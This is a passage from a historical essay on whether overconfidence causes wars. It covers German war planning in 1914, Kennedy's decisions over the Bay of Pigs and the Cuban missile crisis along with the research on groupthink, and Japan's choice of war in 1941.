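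Russia was also becoming a greater danger. Schlieffen wrote his memorandum when defeat by Japan and a revolution had crippled the Russian army. From about 1910, German intelligence reported that Russia could mobilise faster than before. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest the Russian army would be so strong that Germany would have little chance of victory.

The younger Moltke's main change to Schlieffen's route suggests that he doubted the war would be short. Schlieffen had meant to march through the Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke left the Dutch neutral so that Germany could import goods through their country if Britain blockaded the German coast, a precaution that would hardly matter in a war of a few weeks. Because the army now had a narrower route, it had to take Liège by surprise, which left less room for diplomacy once a crisis began. In 1913 Moltke dropped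 the alternative plan for a main attack in the east, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without first attacking France.

Zuber, a historian of German war planning, disputes that the 1905 memorandum was a war plan. He argues that Schlieffen wrote it to make the case for a much larger army, since it relied on 24 divisions that did not exist. Many historians have rejected Zuber's broader claim that there never was a Schlieffen Plan. If he is right about the memorandum, it is poor evidence that Schlieffen thought the existing army could beat France in forty days. Either way, Moltke sent most of the German army through Belgium in 1914.

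France's Plan XVII left Joffre several options. Morgan-Owen argues that Joffre attacked in August 1914 mainly to hold German troops in the west while Russia invaded East Prussia. On this account, he hoped that a series of limited attacks would persuade Germany to negotiate, and did not expect to win the war in one battle. His plans were therefore more cautious than his talk of knowing no law but the offensive.

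Russian planners had earlier intended to withdraw from Poland, which was hard to defend, and finish mobilising behind fortresses further east. After 1911–12 they planned instead to attack Germany to help France, and to attack Austria-Hungary in the hope of a swift success. Some Russian generals doubted that the railways could supply an advance into East Prussia.

Much of the optimism in the Entente countries concerned their allies. France needed a Russian attack, and British observers expected the Russian "steam-roller" to strike the decisive blow. Some people in France and Russia thought Britain could end the war within four months by cutting off Germany's overseas trade. A government can make this kind of mistake without overestimating its own army.

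### The warnings of a long war

The German historian Stig Förster led the revision of the older account in the 1990s. He argued that the younger Moltke and his colleagues knew that the war would be long and that Germany therefore probably could not win it.

Warnings of this kind went back decades. The elder Moltke had led the Prussian armies that defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. In May 1890 he told the German parliament that no great power was now so weak that one or two campaigns could force it to accept harsh terms. "It may be a Seven Years' War, it may be a Thirty Years' War," he said, in the translation in The Spectator's *Two Speeches in the Reichstag*. He was arguing for a larger army, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But his specific argument, that powers with such large armed forces could lose a campaign, recover and fight again, remained relevant in 1914. In 1899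 an English edition of a work by Ivan Bloch, a writer on future war, warned of a catastrophe that would destroy all existing political organisations.

German military experts disagreed about how long a war would last. Like the elder Moltke, the prominent military theorists Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume expected a long war. The younger Moltke had learned much from his uncle and thought a short war improbable, according to the Hamburg Institute for Social Research's *The Ambivalence of Learning*. Schlieffen, however, was convinced that Germany could defeat France within a few weeks. Many of his former students on the General Staff also expected a short war, as did officials in the Prussian War Ministry, which controlled the army's equipment and organisation.

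On 29 July 1914, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, the younger Moltke sent Bethmann Hollweg an appraisal of the crisis. In Moltke (1914), *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, he described how each country's mobilisation would force the next to mobilise. He predicted that, without a miracle, the result would be a war that would "destroy, for decades to come, almost all of European civilization". But he also warned that Germany's military position was worsening daily as Russia and France prepared, and he wanted to know as soon as possible whether they would fight.

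Moltke clearly did not expect an easy war, but he did not estimate how long it would last or whether Germany would win. Even if he was free of the short-war illusion, he could have misjudged Germany's chances, because a leader who expects a long war may still expect to win it.

Lord Kitchener, Britain's war secretary, is famous for predicting a war of at least three years, but he was more careful in the House of Lords on 25 August 1914, soon after taking office. Kitchener (1914) explained that recruits were enlisting for the length of the war or, if it lasted longer than three years, for three years. He planned for an army that might reach thirty divisions within six or seven months, but he said that no one could foretell with any certainty how long the war would last. He avoided overprecision by preparing for a long war without claiming to know that it would happen. His caution did not influence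 Britain's decision to fight, because he joined the government only after Britain had declared war.

### Public words and practical preparations

French officers may have praised the offensive partly to raise morale, much as the elder Moltke stressed how long a future war would be when he was asking for troops. According to Morgan-Owen, the phrase "over by Christmas", often quoted as proof of British optimism, began as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted.

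Preparations can be better evidence than public statements, because they cost money. A country that expected a long war would need large stocks of food and ammunition, and factories able to produce more. The younger Moltke tried to introduce long-term stockpiling, but the War Ministry blocked him. Its officials assumed that modern economies were so fragile that the side that lost the opening battles would stop fighting.

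That assumption is some of the best evidence for sincere belief in a short war, but it is not conclusive. The ministry answered to the chancellor, who set the army's budget with domestic politics and public finance in mind. Officials who did not want to pay for a stockpile had a reason to believe, or at least to argue, that the army would not need one. Nor can Germany's lack of preparation show what Moltke expected, because he had asked for more.

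British preparations fit the expectation of a long war more closely. The government insured merchant ships against war risks, bought sugar to prevent shortages and requisitioned millions of tons of shipping. In mid-August Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, proposed ordering new destroyers and submarines, the earliest of which would not enter service until the middle of 1915. Britain also began to raise a mass army that would not be ready until well into 1915.

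These measures show that British leaders thought a long war likely enough to be worth preparing for. But like Kitchener's speech, most of this evidence dates from after the decision to fight, so ministers might have had different expectations in July. They also had less to fear from a long war than the Germans did, because time would allow Britain to use its money, ships and overseas manpower.

### Confidence, gambling and avoidance

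The German decision has at least three possible explanations. Leaders may have sincerely expected a quick victory, they may have gambled because they feared that delay would be worse, or they may have planned for a short war because they could not bear to think through a long one. These explanations can apply to different leaders, and sometimes more than one applies to the same leader.

Sincere confidence in a short war fits Schlieffen and the War Ministry well, but not the younger Moltke. He was pessimistic about the war as a whole, though too hopeful about some of the steps leading into it. As late as 3 August he counted on the possibility that Belgium would come to an understanding with Germany once it realised how serious the situation was, but Belgium resisted. Gottlieb von Jagow, the head of the German foreign office, had suggested in February that the German fleet might make Britain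 hesitate to defend France, but Britain fought.

There is strong evidence that Moltke was willing to gamble. In December 1912 he said of a future war, "the sooner, the better". Annika Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, finds that he pressed for war consistently and with growing conviction because he thought Germany was running out of time. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, goes further, arguing that German leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" to dominate Europe, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. Jarausch (2012), in *The illusion of limited war*, describes Bethmann Hollweg's policy as a "calculated risk".

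The previous section's example, with values of 100 for victory, −100 for defeat, 0 for peace and a further −40 for fighting, can show when such a gamble is reasonable. Suppose a general thinks Germany has a 45 per cent chance of victory in 1914 but only a 20 per cent chance in 1917. War is then worth −50 in 1914 and −100 in 1917. If war by 1917 is certain, the general should prefer to fight in 1914. If the chance of war by 1917 is only 25 per cent, waiting is worth −25, and the general should prefer to wait. The two options are equal when the chance of a later war is 50 per cent.

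The decision in this example depends on how certain the general is that war is coming, not on overrating the army. German generals had a bad record of predicting war. The elder Moltke thought war with both France and Russia inevitable within a few years of 1871, and he urged preventive war in 1875 and 1887. Schlieffen did the same in 1905. Each time, the political leaders refused, and the war the generals feared did not come for years. By 1914 the General Staff again thought war inevitable. Yet Europe had come through several war scares without a general war, and the historian Holger Afflerbach finds at least as much evidence that people expected negotiation and restraint to keep working.

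The General Staff's fatalism may therefore have been a case of overprecision. It is hard to be sure, because war did come in 1914. But the outbreak of war does not confirm the staff's forecast, because the staff helped to bring the war about. The staff may also have been right about Russian growth and wrong only about what Russia would do with its strength.

In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) asks why all the great powers on the European continent saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war, and argues that theories of rational bargaining cannot easily explain this. If delay would improve Russia's chances against Germany, Russia should have wanted to wait. Both countries could reasonably prefer 1914 only if other things mattered to them, such as whether their allies would still help them later. Otherwise, at least one had misjudged the balance of power.

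Neither confidence nor gambling fully explains why Germany planned so thoroughly for the opening campaign and so little for what might follow. Critics including Allan Mitchell pressed Förster on this point. In a review of *Lange und kurze Wege in den Ersten Weltkrieg* (1998), a collection that includes an essay by Förster, Mitchell objected that Förster could not satisfactorily explain why Moltke kept the plan if he doubted it would work, and noted that Förster had hedged his argument with calls for more research.

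Moltke may have planned for a short war partly because he had no better option. If Germany could not win a long war, a plan for a short one offered its best chance of victory, even if the plan was unlikely to succeed. Choosing such a plan need not involve bias, provided the planner also considers not fighting. But generals had strong reasons to avoid concluding that Germany should not fight. Förster argues that their high position in German society depended on their claim to be able to deliver victory. A chief of staff who told the chancellor that Germany could no longer win a major war would have undermined that claim.

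The German navy is a clearer example of avoidance. Its leaders had prepared for a decisive battle near the island of Heligoland because they assumed the British fleet would come close to the German coast. In 1912 Britain began planning to blockade Germany from a distance instead. In a 1913 war game, the head of the German admiralty staff tested an attack on the British fleet in its own waters, and the German fleet was annihilated. The navy never developed an alternative plan, although it had good reason to think that neither a battle near its own coast nor an attack on Britain would work.

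The army's failure to work out a campaign in the east and the government's failure to plan for a war economy are similar. Bad organisation may explain some of this, because only the emperor had authority over the army, the navy and the civilian government, and he was not capable of coordinating them. Avoidance describes these institutions better than it describes Moltke, who at least tried to build up stocks and protect a supply route. His doubts about the plan led him to take these precautions, but not to oppose the war. Austria-Hungary's planners likewise concentrated on an initial local advantage, even though they had good reason to expect a long European war.

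Later decisions also count against the idea that leaders fight only when they expect a short war. The Ottoman Empire, Italy, Bulgaria and Romania all joined the war when their leaders must already have known how destructive it was, though they may have hoped that their own entry would quickly tip the balance. Japan's leaders in 1941 and American leaders in Vietnam in 1965 also chose war despite serious doubts.

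Most recent specialists reject the idea that Europe's leaders shared a belief in a short war. Morgan-Owen finds that planners on all sides feared a costly war of uncertain length, and Stein concludes that great illusions about the coming war were not widespread in Germany. Specialists disagree more about motive. Lieber emphasises a drive for dominance, Mombauer a fear of decline, and Förster the army's position in society. The present agreement may not last. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016) points out that each earlier consensus about the war's origins was short-lived.

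It is also uncertain how much the generals' expectations mattered. Morgan-Owen stresses that civilians made the decision for war in Germany, Britain and France, and that many were pessimistic and regretful. But Mombauer finds that German civilians often accepted military thinking without question, and by then Moltke had left them with only one plan. Bethmann Hollweg could reject the idea of a short war and still believe the General Staff's warning that Germany's position would only get worse.

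The best evidence for choosing between the explanations would be prewar private estimates of how likely Germany was to win in 1914 and how likely war was if Germany waited. Moltke's stockpiling proposals and his decision about the Netherlands show that he took the possibility of a long war seriously, but they do not show how he estimated either probability. His private papers might have helped, but his widow heavily edited the selection she published in 1922, when Germans were arguing about their country's guilt for the war. His eldest son burned most of the papers in 1945 as Soviet troops reached Berlin.

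## The Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the missile crisis in 1962

In April 1961 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days, killing more than 100 and capturing about 1,200. Unlike the German generals of 1914, some of the American planners estimated their chances in numbers. General David Gray, who led the military's review of the plan, recalled that the chance of success had seemed about three in ten. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, put it at two in three.

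After the Bay of Pigs invasion failed, President John F. Kennedy asked how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis blamed their wish to agree with one another rather than stupidity, because the group included some of the ablest people in American government. Eighteen months later, Kennedy and many of the same advisers worked differently and handled the far more dangerous missile crisis without a war.

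### What the invasion depended on

On 3 February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*). The exiles then numbered 1,004. Cuba had 32,000 soldiers and police, and a militia of 200,000 to 300,000 whose fighting ability the Chiefs doubted. The nearest large army force was about 100 miles from Trinidad, and the Chiefs thought the Cubans would need about four days to mount a coordinated attack. But they warned that the exiles' supplies would be inadequate against even moderate, determined resistance. Without a popular uprising or large reinforcements, they expected the Cuban army to destroy the beachhead eventually.

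The exiles also needed surprise, because their aircraft had to destroy Castro's small air force on the ground. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case by Bates and Rosenbloom (1998), reports that the New York Times revealed in January where the exiles were training in Guatemala, and that three officers who inspected the camp in late February put the odds against surprise at 85 to 15. The officers also reported that the invasion would fail without surprise. If they were right on both points, the chance of success was at most 15 per cent, half of Gray's figure and less than a quarter of Bissell's.

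Bissell told Kennedy that a quarter of the Cuban population would actively support the exiles, although the CIA's own analysts had repeatedly reported that Castro was very popular. After the defeat, officials disagreed about whether they had counted on an immediate uprising. According to the CIA's history of the official inquiry, held by the National Security Archive, the president's brother Robert Kennedy asked why the agency had acquired arms for 30,000 men if it had not expected an uprising. Nobody told the Cuban underground the date of the landing, and Castro's police arrested 200,000 people in Havana alone.

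If the landing failed, the exiles were supposed to become guerrillas. Under a plan now in the National Archives, they would withdraw to the Escambray Mountains if they could not hold the town of Trinidad. In March, Kennedy rejected Trinidad because a landing there would look too much like an American invasion, and within days the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs. Swamps surrounded the new site, and the mountains were 80 miles away. According to Bates and Rosenbloom, nobody pointed this out to Kennedy. On 8 April he still believed that the men could "melt into the mountains" if things went wrong.

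The escape route mattered because it made failure look cheap. Suppose that success is worth 100, doing nothing is worth 0 and failure costs *L*. If *p* is the chance of success, the invasion is worth attempting when:

100*p* > *L*(1 − *p*)

The invasion is worthwhile if the loss from failure is below 200 when *p* is two in three, or below about 43 when *p* is three in ten. A president who accepted the lower odds could still reasonably approve the landing if the men could escape and keep fighting, but moving the landing to a swamp removed that justification.

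Kennedy also believed that he could hide the American role, and he weakened the invasion plan in order to do so. He had the first air strike reduced, and on 16 April he cancelled the second. The next morning Castro's remaining aircraft sank the ships carrying most of the exiles' ammunition and communications equipment. The cancellation made the defeat quicker and more certain. But by the Chiefs' reasoning, the exiles would probably have lost anyway without an uprising or American troops, which Kennedy had ruled out using. Bissell later said that officials had deluded themselves about secrecy. Their belief that they could maintain it reflected an exaggerated sense of control, which is one of the positive illusions, but did not involve overrating the exiles as soldiers.

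### How a "fair chance" lost its number

The Chiefs ended their evaluation by giving the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". Gray had meant this as a warning, and Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, compares it to a grade of C on a test. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered taking it that way. Whatever others believed, he supported the plan believing the odds were poor, because he thought the United States would get no better opportunity to overthrow Castro.

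Other officials read the phrase as approval. General David Shoup, who headed the Marine Corps and advised Kennedy, said afterwards that the plan should have accomplished its mission. Supporters of the invasion repeatedly cited the Chiefs' judgement in briefing papers. In a paper that the A-Mark Foundation quotes, Bissell wrote of a "good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least of starting a damaging civil war. Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

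The misunderstanding had other causes besides the wording. Bates and Rosenbloom report that Gray's committee had been more pessimistic than the Chiefs' final report. The Chiefs regarded the invasion as the CIA's business and thought it improper to volunteer criticism. Kennedy's staff did not know this and took the lack of criticism for support. The Chiefs had also been assessing the Trinidad plan. When they reviewed the alternatives in March, they called the Bay of Pigs the best of the new sites but still preferred Trinidad, and senior civilians seem to have overlooked this.

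Stating the odds as a number would have prevented at least the first mistake, since nobody can read "three in ten" as an endorsement. It would also have shown Kennedy that the Chiefs' estimate differed from Bissell's, and he could then have asked them to explain the difference. Friedman reports that decision-makers who receive explicit probabilities become more cautious about risking lives and resources.

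Numbers can also cause confusion. In April 2011 President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. One CIA official said 95 per cent, the agency's deputy director said about 60, and teams told to argue the sceptical case said as little as 30 or 40. Others said around 70 or 80. Obama complained that the discussion had produced more confusion instead of more certainty. But his advisers did disagree, and he might not have known it if they had all said "probably". The numbers could still have been wrong, and *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* shows that officials are about as overconfident when they use numbers as when they use words.

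### What became of the doubts

Kennedy could have heard several objections. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on his staff, wrote to him in February opposing the invasion, mainly because it would harm America's reputation. Schlesinger then kept quiet in meetings because he feared becoming known as a nuisance. Chester Bowles, the second-ranking official at the State Department, learned of the plan in late March and wrote a harsh memorandum calling it wrong and impractical. He gave it to his superior, Dean Rusk, who offered only gentle warnings at the planning meetings.

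Senator William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told Kennedy that the exiles might meet resistance they could not overcome alone, and that the United States would then have to accept defeat or send its own forces. Fulbright repeated his case at a meeting on 4 April. Kennedy then went round the table asking his advisers for a yes or no, without discussing what Fulbright had said. Nobody voted no, though several later claimed to have had serious doubts. Schlesinger, whom Kennedy had not asked, opposed the plan privately after the meeting and again in writing. A week later Robert Kennedy told him that the president had made up his mind and that he should not push the matter.

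A leader who hears no objections can become far too confident even by reasoning correctly from a mistaken assumption. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a plan has a fatal flaw. Each of ten advisers would independently have a 40 per cent chance of noticing it, and nobody objects to a sound plan. If advisers always speak up, the chance that all ten stay silent about a flawed plan is:

0.6¹⁰ = 0.006

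Hearing no objection would then reduce the chance of a flaw from 50 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But if an adviser who notices the flaw mentions it only one time in five, each has just an 8 per cent chance of raising it. The chance of silence about a flawed plan becomes:

0.92¹⁰ = 0.43

In that case, the chance that the plan is flawed after a meeting where no one objects is still about 30 per cent. A president who wrongly believes that advisers speak freely will be much too sure of the plan.

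Kennedy kept questioning Bissell about the expected uprising and withheld final approval until the day before the landing, but by 8 April he thought the plan had a strong chance of success. On 13 April he received a report from Colonel Jack Hawkins, a Marine working with the exiles, who shared their confidence that they would win. Robert Kennedy thought this report did more than any other paper to persuade the president. The exiles' confidence was poor evidence that the invasion would succeed, because their CIA trainers had told them that they were only a small part of the invasion force and that American help would follow.

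### Groupthink in theory and in this case

Janis proposed that certain conditions lead a group to seek agreement too early, that this produces recognisable symptoms, and that the group then makes a badly considered decision. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, sets out the steps in his review of the research:

1. **Prior conditions.** The group is close-knit and cut off from outsiders. Its leader promotes a preferred choice, and it has no methodical way of comparing options. Janis later added that the members think alike, are under stress from an outside threat and have low self-esteem.
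2. **Symptoms.** Members feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings and hold a crude picture of the enemy. They keep their doubts to themselves and take silence for agreement. They put pressure on dissenters, and some become "mindguards", who protect the group from unwelcome information.
3. **Defects in the decision.** The group considers too few aims and options, neglects the risks of its favourite and does not return to options it has rejected. It looks for little information, favours whatever supports its choice and makes no proper plan for failure.

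The symptoms and defects of groupthink fit the Bay of Pigs well. Schlesinger censored himself, Robert Kennedy acted as a mindguard, and the vote on 4 April gave a false impression of unanimity. If the invasion failed, the men were supposed to retreat to mountains that they could not reach. Schlesinger also remembered the new administration's mood as euphoric.

The prior conditions fit less well. Kennedy had been president for less than three months, so his advisers had had little time to become a close-knit group. The plan's main advocates, Bissell and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had begun the project under the previous president, Dwight Eisenhower. When Kennedy hesitated, Dulles asked whether he was going to be less anti-communist than Eisenhower. Some of the worst errors also occurred before the advisers met. Even a fully open discussion in the White House would have started from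 the Chiefs' softened estimate, unless someone had asked what Gray's committee really thought.

### The missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers, later known as the Executive Committee, who debated in secret for most of a week. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade to stop further weapons shipments. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

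Janis treated the missile crisis as an example of how groups can avoid groupthink. Participants described several changes in procedure since the Bay of Pigs, most of which would have addressed a specific failure in 1961.

| What the group did in 1962 | What it could have done in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Kennedy stayed away from some meetings. | Advisers could have argued without watching his reaction. |
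| Each adviser questioned every part of a proposal, whichever department it came from. | The Joint Chiefs could have criticised a CIA operation without seeming to interfere. |
| Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, pressed for the weaknesses in each proposal. | Someone might have asked how the exiles would reach the mountains. |
| Small groups drafted rival plans and then criticised one another's. | Kennedy could have compared the landing with a developed alternative. |
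| Outside experts and junior officials joined the discussion. | The CIA's analysts could have disputed Bissell's forecast of popular support. |

The extra days of debate probably mattered, since Kennedy leaned towards bombing the missile sites on the first day and preferred the blockade by the end of the week. Military advice was also more exact. According to McNamara's notes of a meeting on 21 October, General Maxwell Taylor, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the air force could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles. Kennedy could see from this that an attack would leave some missiles able to fire, which he could not have learned from the phrase "good chance of success". However, he was already leaning towards the blockade, so the estimate may only have confirmed his choice.

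Comparing the two cases cannot show how much the new procedures achieved, because other things had also changed. Dulles and Bissell, the strongest advocates of the 1961 invasion, had left the government. Kennedy had learned to distrust confident assurances, and a mistake now could have caused a nuclear war. The advisers also had a new problem, whereas in 1961 they faced a plan already under way and a brigade of armed exiles who would be hard to disband. Any of these differences could have made them more careful. Johnson treats the missile crisis as a case where leaders kept positive illusions in check, but it is hard to tell whether better discussion or fear was responsible.

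Clark McCauley, a psychologist whose work Esser reviews, argued that even the Executive Committee showed groupthink at first. It quickly agreed that the missiles required a tough, military response, and only then debated carefully which kind. On this view, the group chose well among coercive options but hardly considered whether it needed one. On 27 October Kennedy confided in only some of its members about the missiles in Turkey. A small circle helped to end this crisis, and a small circle also decided on war with Iran in 2026, so size alone is a poor guide to how well a group will decide.

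Even with good procedures, the advisers could not consider facts that none of them had. American intelligence estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were about 40,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that could have destroyed an invasion force. An invasion would have been much riskier than the advisers who favoured it believed. The U.S. Institute of Peace notes that historians have pored over 43 hours of White House tapes, but the tapes record only one part of the crisis and do not reveal these dangers.

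### Evidence from other cases and from the laboratory

Groupthink became famous much faster than researchers tested it. *Beyond Fiasco*, a critique of the theory, counts more than 700 citations of Janis's work in the three and a half years to June 1992. Esser found only tens of empirical studies from the theory's first 25 years. Janis also deliberately chose an insulting name, modelled on George Orwell's "doublethink", and this choice makes it easy to apply the term to any failure after the event.

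In 1998 Roderick Kramer, a Stanford researcher on organisations, re-examined the Bay of Pigs using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had not had. He concluded that the wish to preserve a close-knit group had mattered less than Janis thought, and that Kennedy had judged his options mainly by their political consequences, especially the danger of looking weak or damaging his reputation. The record supports much of this. Kennedy moved the landing and cut the air strikes to hide the American role. He also said that if he had to get rid of the exiles, it was better to "dump them in Cuba" than in the United States.

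Political fear explains why Kennedy wanted to go ahead and why he changed the plan, but not why he believed the men could still escape, since a disaster would damage his reputation more than a cancellation. Explaining that belief requires looking at who knew about the change of site and why they did not tell him. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers an explanation closer to Janis's, in which a "runaway norm" within the group becomes more and more extreme. This could explain the pressure to be tough on Castro, but hardly Kennedy's mistake about the geography.

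Philip Tetlock and colleagues made the most ambitious comparison of historical cases in 1992. They studied ten decisions with a Q-sort, in which a coder ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group as a particular historian portrays it. They then compared the resulting profiles with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his main cases, five as groupthink, including the Bay of Pigs, and two as careful decision-making, including the missile crisis.

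The causal analysis was less favourable to Janis. Faults in organisation and procedure were strongly linked to premature agreement, which was linked to the symptoms of groupthink and then to defective decisions. Close-knit membership and stressful situations had little connection with premature agreement. McCauley also found that cohesion and time pressure did not predict groupthink. He argued that members of the Bay of Pigs group had complied in public without being persuaded, whereas Janis had mostly described people who come to believe what the group believes.

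Tetlock's coders relied on historians who knew how each decision had turned out and may also have known Janis's theory. A historian explaining a fiasco will look for silenced critics, so the agreement with Janis is weaker evidence than it seems. The two additional American cases are more informative. Tetlock's team did not classify President Ford's 1975 operation to recover the ship Mayaguez as groupthink, or the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, which failed and left eight servicemen dead. The Iran case shows that a careful group can still fail, and that the coders were evidently not labelling every bad result as groupthink.

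Better procedures do seem to go with better results. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for the seven defects, and found that decisions with more defects had worse outcomes for American interests and for international conflict. But a crisis that gives leaders time and good information may be easier both to discuss properly and to solve. In *Decision-Making during Crisis*, Beckner likewise found that decision-making in three of Kennedy's crises was poorer where there was more groupthink. This adds little, because there are only three cases and the symptoms of groupthink overlap with the definition of poor decision-making.

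Esser's review covers eleven laboratory studies, which avoid the problem of hindsight. In the main ones, researchers varied how a group's leader behaved or how close-knit the group was, for instance by using friends instead of strangers. Cohesion had little or no effect. In three studies, members of close-knit groups censored themselves less, the opposite of what Janis expected. A separate analysis of nine studies found no overall link between cohesion and decision quality, although there were hints that large groups whose members liked one another did worse.

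Directive leadership had clearer effects. Groups whose leaders pushed a solution usually considered fewer facts or fewer options. In an experiment by Carrie Leana, groups tended to adopt the leader's solution even though their members privately agreed with it less, which resembles the compliance that McCauley saw in the Bay of Pigs decision. Methodical procedures also had some support. In one experiment, groups whose members expected to answer for the decision found it harder to agree, but they made better decisions and took fewer risks. Laboratory groups meet only briefly, so they may never develop the loyalty that Janis had in mind. The tests therefore support his claim about leaders more strongly than they weaken his claim about cohesion.

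### Whether groups correct individual bias

Even a group free of groupthink may keep the biases of its members. Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this in three large experiments on biases that tend to favour conflict: taking greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, reading hostile intent into harmful acts, and valuing an offer less when it comes from a rival. They compared people deciding alone with groups that had a leader and groups of equals. Both kinds of group were about as biased as the individuals, and diverse groups were no less biased than uniform ones.

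In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Wayne said that the research challenged the idea that groups are a panacea. The experiments give reason to doubt that a leader's bias will disappear once other people join the discussion. However, they did not test overconfidence itself, and the participants did not have the expertise or weeks of preparation that a president's advisers may have.

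The finding is compatible with the laboratory evidence on leaders and procedures, because discussion helps most when members know different things. In 1961 somebody knew how far away the mountains were, and Gray knew what he had meant by "fair". Better procedures could have brought both facts to Kennedy, but could not have corrected an error that everyone at the table shared. In 1962, for example, nobody at the table knew about the short-range nuclear weapons.

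Janis's description of how advisers suppress doubts has therefore held up better than his explanation of why they do it. There is good support for his advice that leaders should hold back their own preferences and make the group examine alternatives, but little for the idea that friendship or loyalty within the group is the main danger. At the Bay of Pigs, deference to the CIA, fear of looking weak and secrecy between departments can explain most of the advisers' silence, and all three can occur among people who barely know one another.

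## Japan in 1941 and the United States in Vietnam in 1965

Japan's leaders in 1941 and President Lyndon Johnson in 1965 knew more about the risks they were taking than Kennedy did when he approved the Bay of Pigs landing, because he didn't know some of the most important facts against it. Their own officials had warned them that they might lose, and they went to war even though they partly believed the warnings. That makes these hard cases for the theory that overconfidence causes wars.

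A government deciding on war has to judge both whether its forces can win the battles and whether the enemy will then give up. If it needs both, then:

chance of success = chance of winning the battles × chance that the enemy then gives up

If a state has a 90 per cent chance of winning the battles and a 20 per cent chance that the enemy then gives up, its chance of success is only 18 per cent. A military staff can estimate its chances in battle partly by counting ships and aircraft. Whether the enemy will give up depends on how much it cares about the outcome, which is harder to measure and leaves more room for wishful thinking.

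### Oil, ships and the timing of Japan's attack

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. In July 1941 it occupied southern French Indochina, which put its forces within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Roosevelt meant to let some oil through because he thought a complete embargo would provoke an attack on the East Indies. But officials in the State and Treasury Departments refused every Japanese application, and Roosevelt did not reverse them when he found out.

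Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States. Its reserves would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less in a major war. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the national planning board, told a conference of leaders that the stocks would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. Two months later Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, said that the armed forces would have no oil in two years. On either estimate, Japan would soon be unable to fight. The East Indies produced only 3 per cent of the world's oil, compared with America's 63 per cent, but their output was enough to replace Japan's imports.

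The naval balance was also about to turn against Japan. In late 1941 the Japanese navy had 70 per cent of the tonnage of the American navy. Japanese planners correctly expected American shipbuilding to reduce this to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. If war was coming anyway, Japan was better off fighting soon. Some German generals had reasoned the same way in 1914.

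Japan's leaders were too sure that war was coming. They believed the United States would fight if Japan attacked only the British and Dutch colonies, so they decided to strike American forces first. Roosevelt privately promised the British his support a few days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. But only Congress could declare war, and in August the House of Representatives had extended conscription by a single vote. Japanese leaders seem not to have considered how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to bring the country into a war over European colonies.

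American officials misjudged Japan in turn. Dean Acheson, who helped enforce the embargo, thought that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. He was right about the disaster, but the prospect of it did not deter Japan. The American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, warned in November that Japan might risk "national hara kiri" rather than yield to foreign pressure.

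### What Japan's leaders expected

In the summer of 1941, the Total War Research Institute, which the cabinet had set up, simulated a war with the United States and forecast that Japan would lose. A research unit in the Army Ministry reached the same conclusion. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba asked in *Reflection by Prime Minister* (2025), his statement for the eightieth anniversary of the war's end, why the government had gone to war despite these forecasts. Ignorance does not explain the decision well. Moriyama, in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, calls the idea that the Japanese use information poorly a stereotype.

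According to later accounts, Tojo, then army minister, replied to the institute that real war differs from a desk exercise, and that Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 without expecting to. His exact words are uncertain. The 1905 victory showed that a forecast of defeat could be wrong, but it was weak evidence against this one. Russia had also made peace during a revolution at home, whereas the United States was politically stable and had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity.

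Tojo himself did not sound certain of victory. Ishiba quotes him as telling Fumimaro Konoe, the prime minister until October, that a man must sometimes close his eyes and leap from the stage at Kiyomizu Temple, a high wooden platform in Kyoto. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, compared the war to dangerous surgery for a grave illness. He said Japan might perish whether it fought or not, but that a nation that perished without fighting would also lose its soul.

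Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet and prepared the attack on Pearl Harbor, was more pessimistic. In 1940 he told Konoe that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year" but had no confidence in a war of two or three years. About two months before the attack, he wrote, "We must not start a war with so little chance of success," and predicted a long war that would exhaust Japan's resources.

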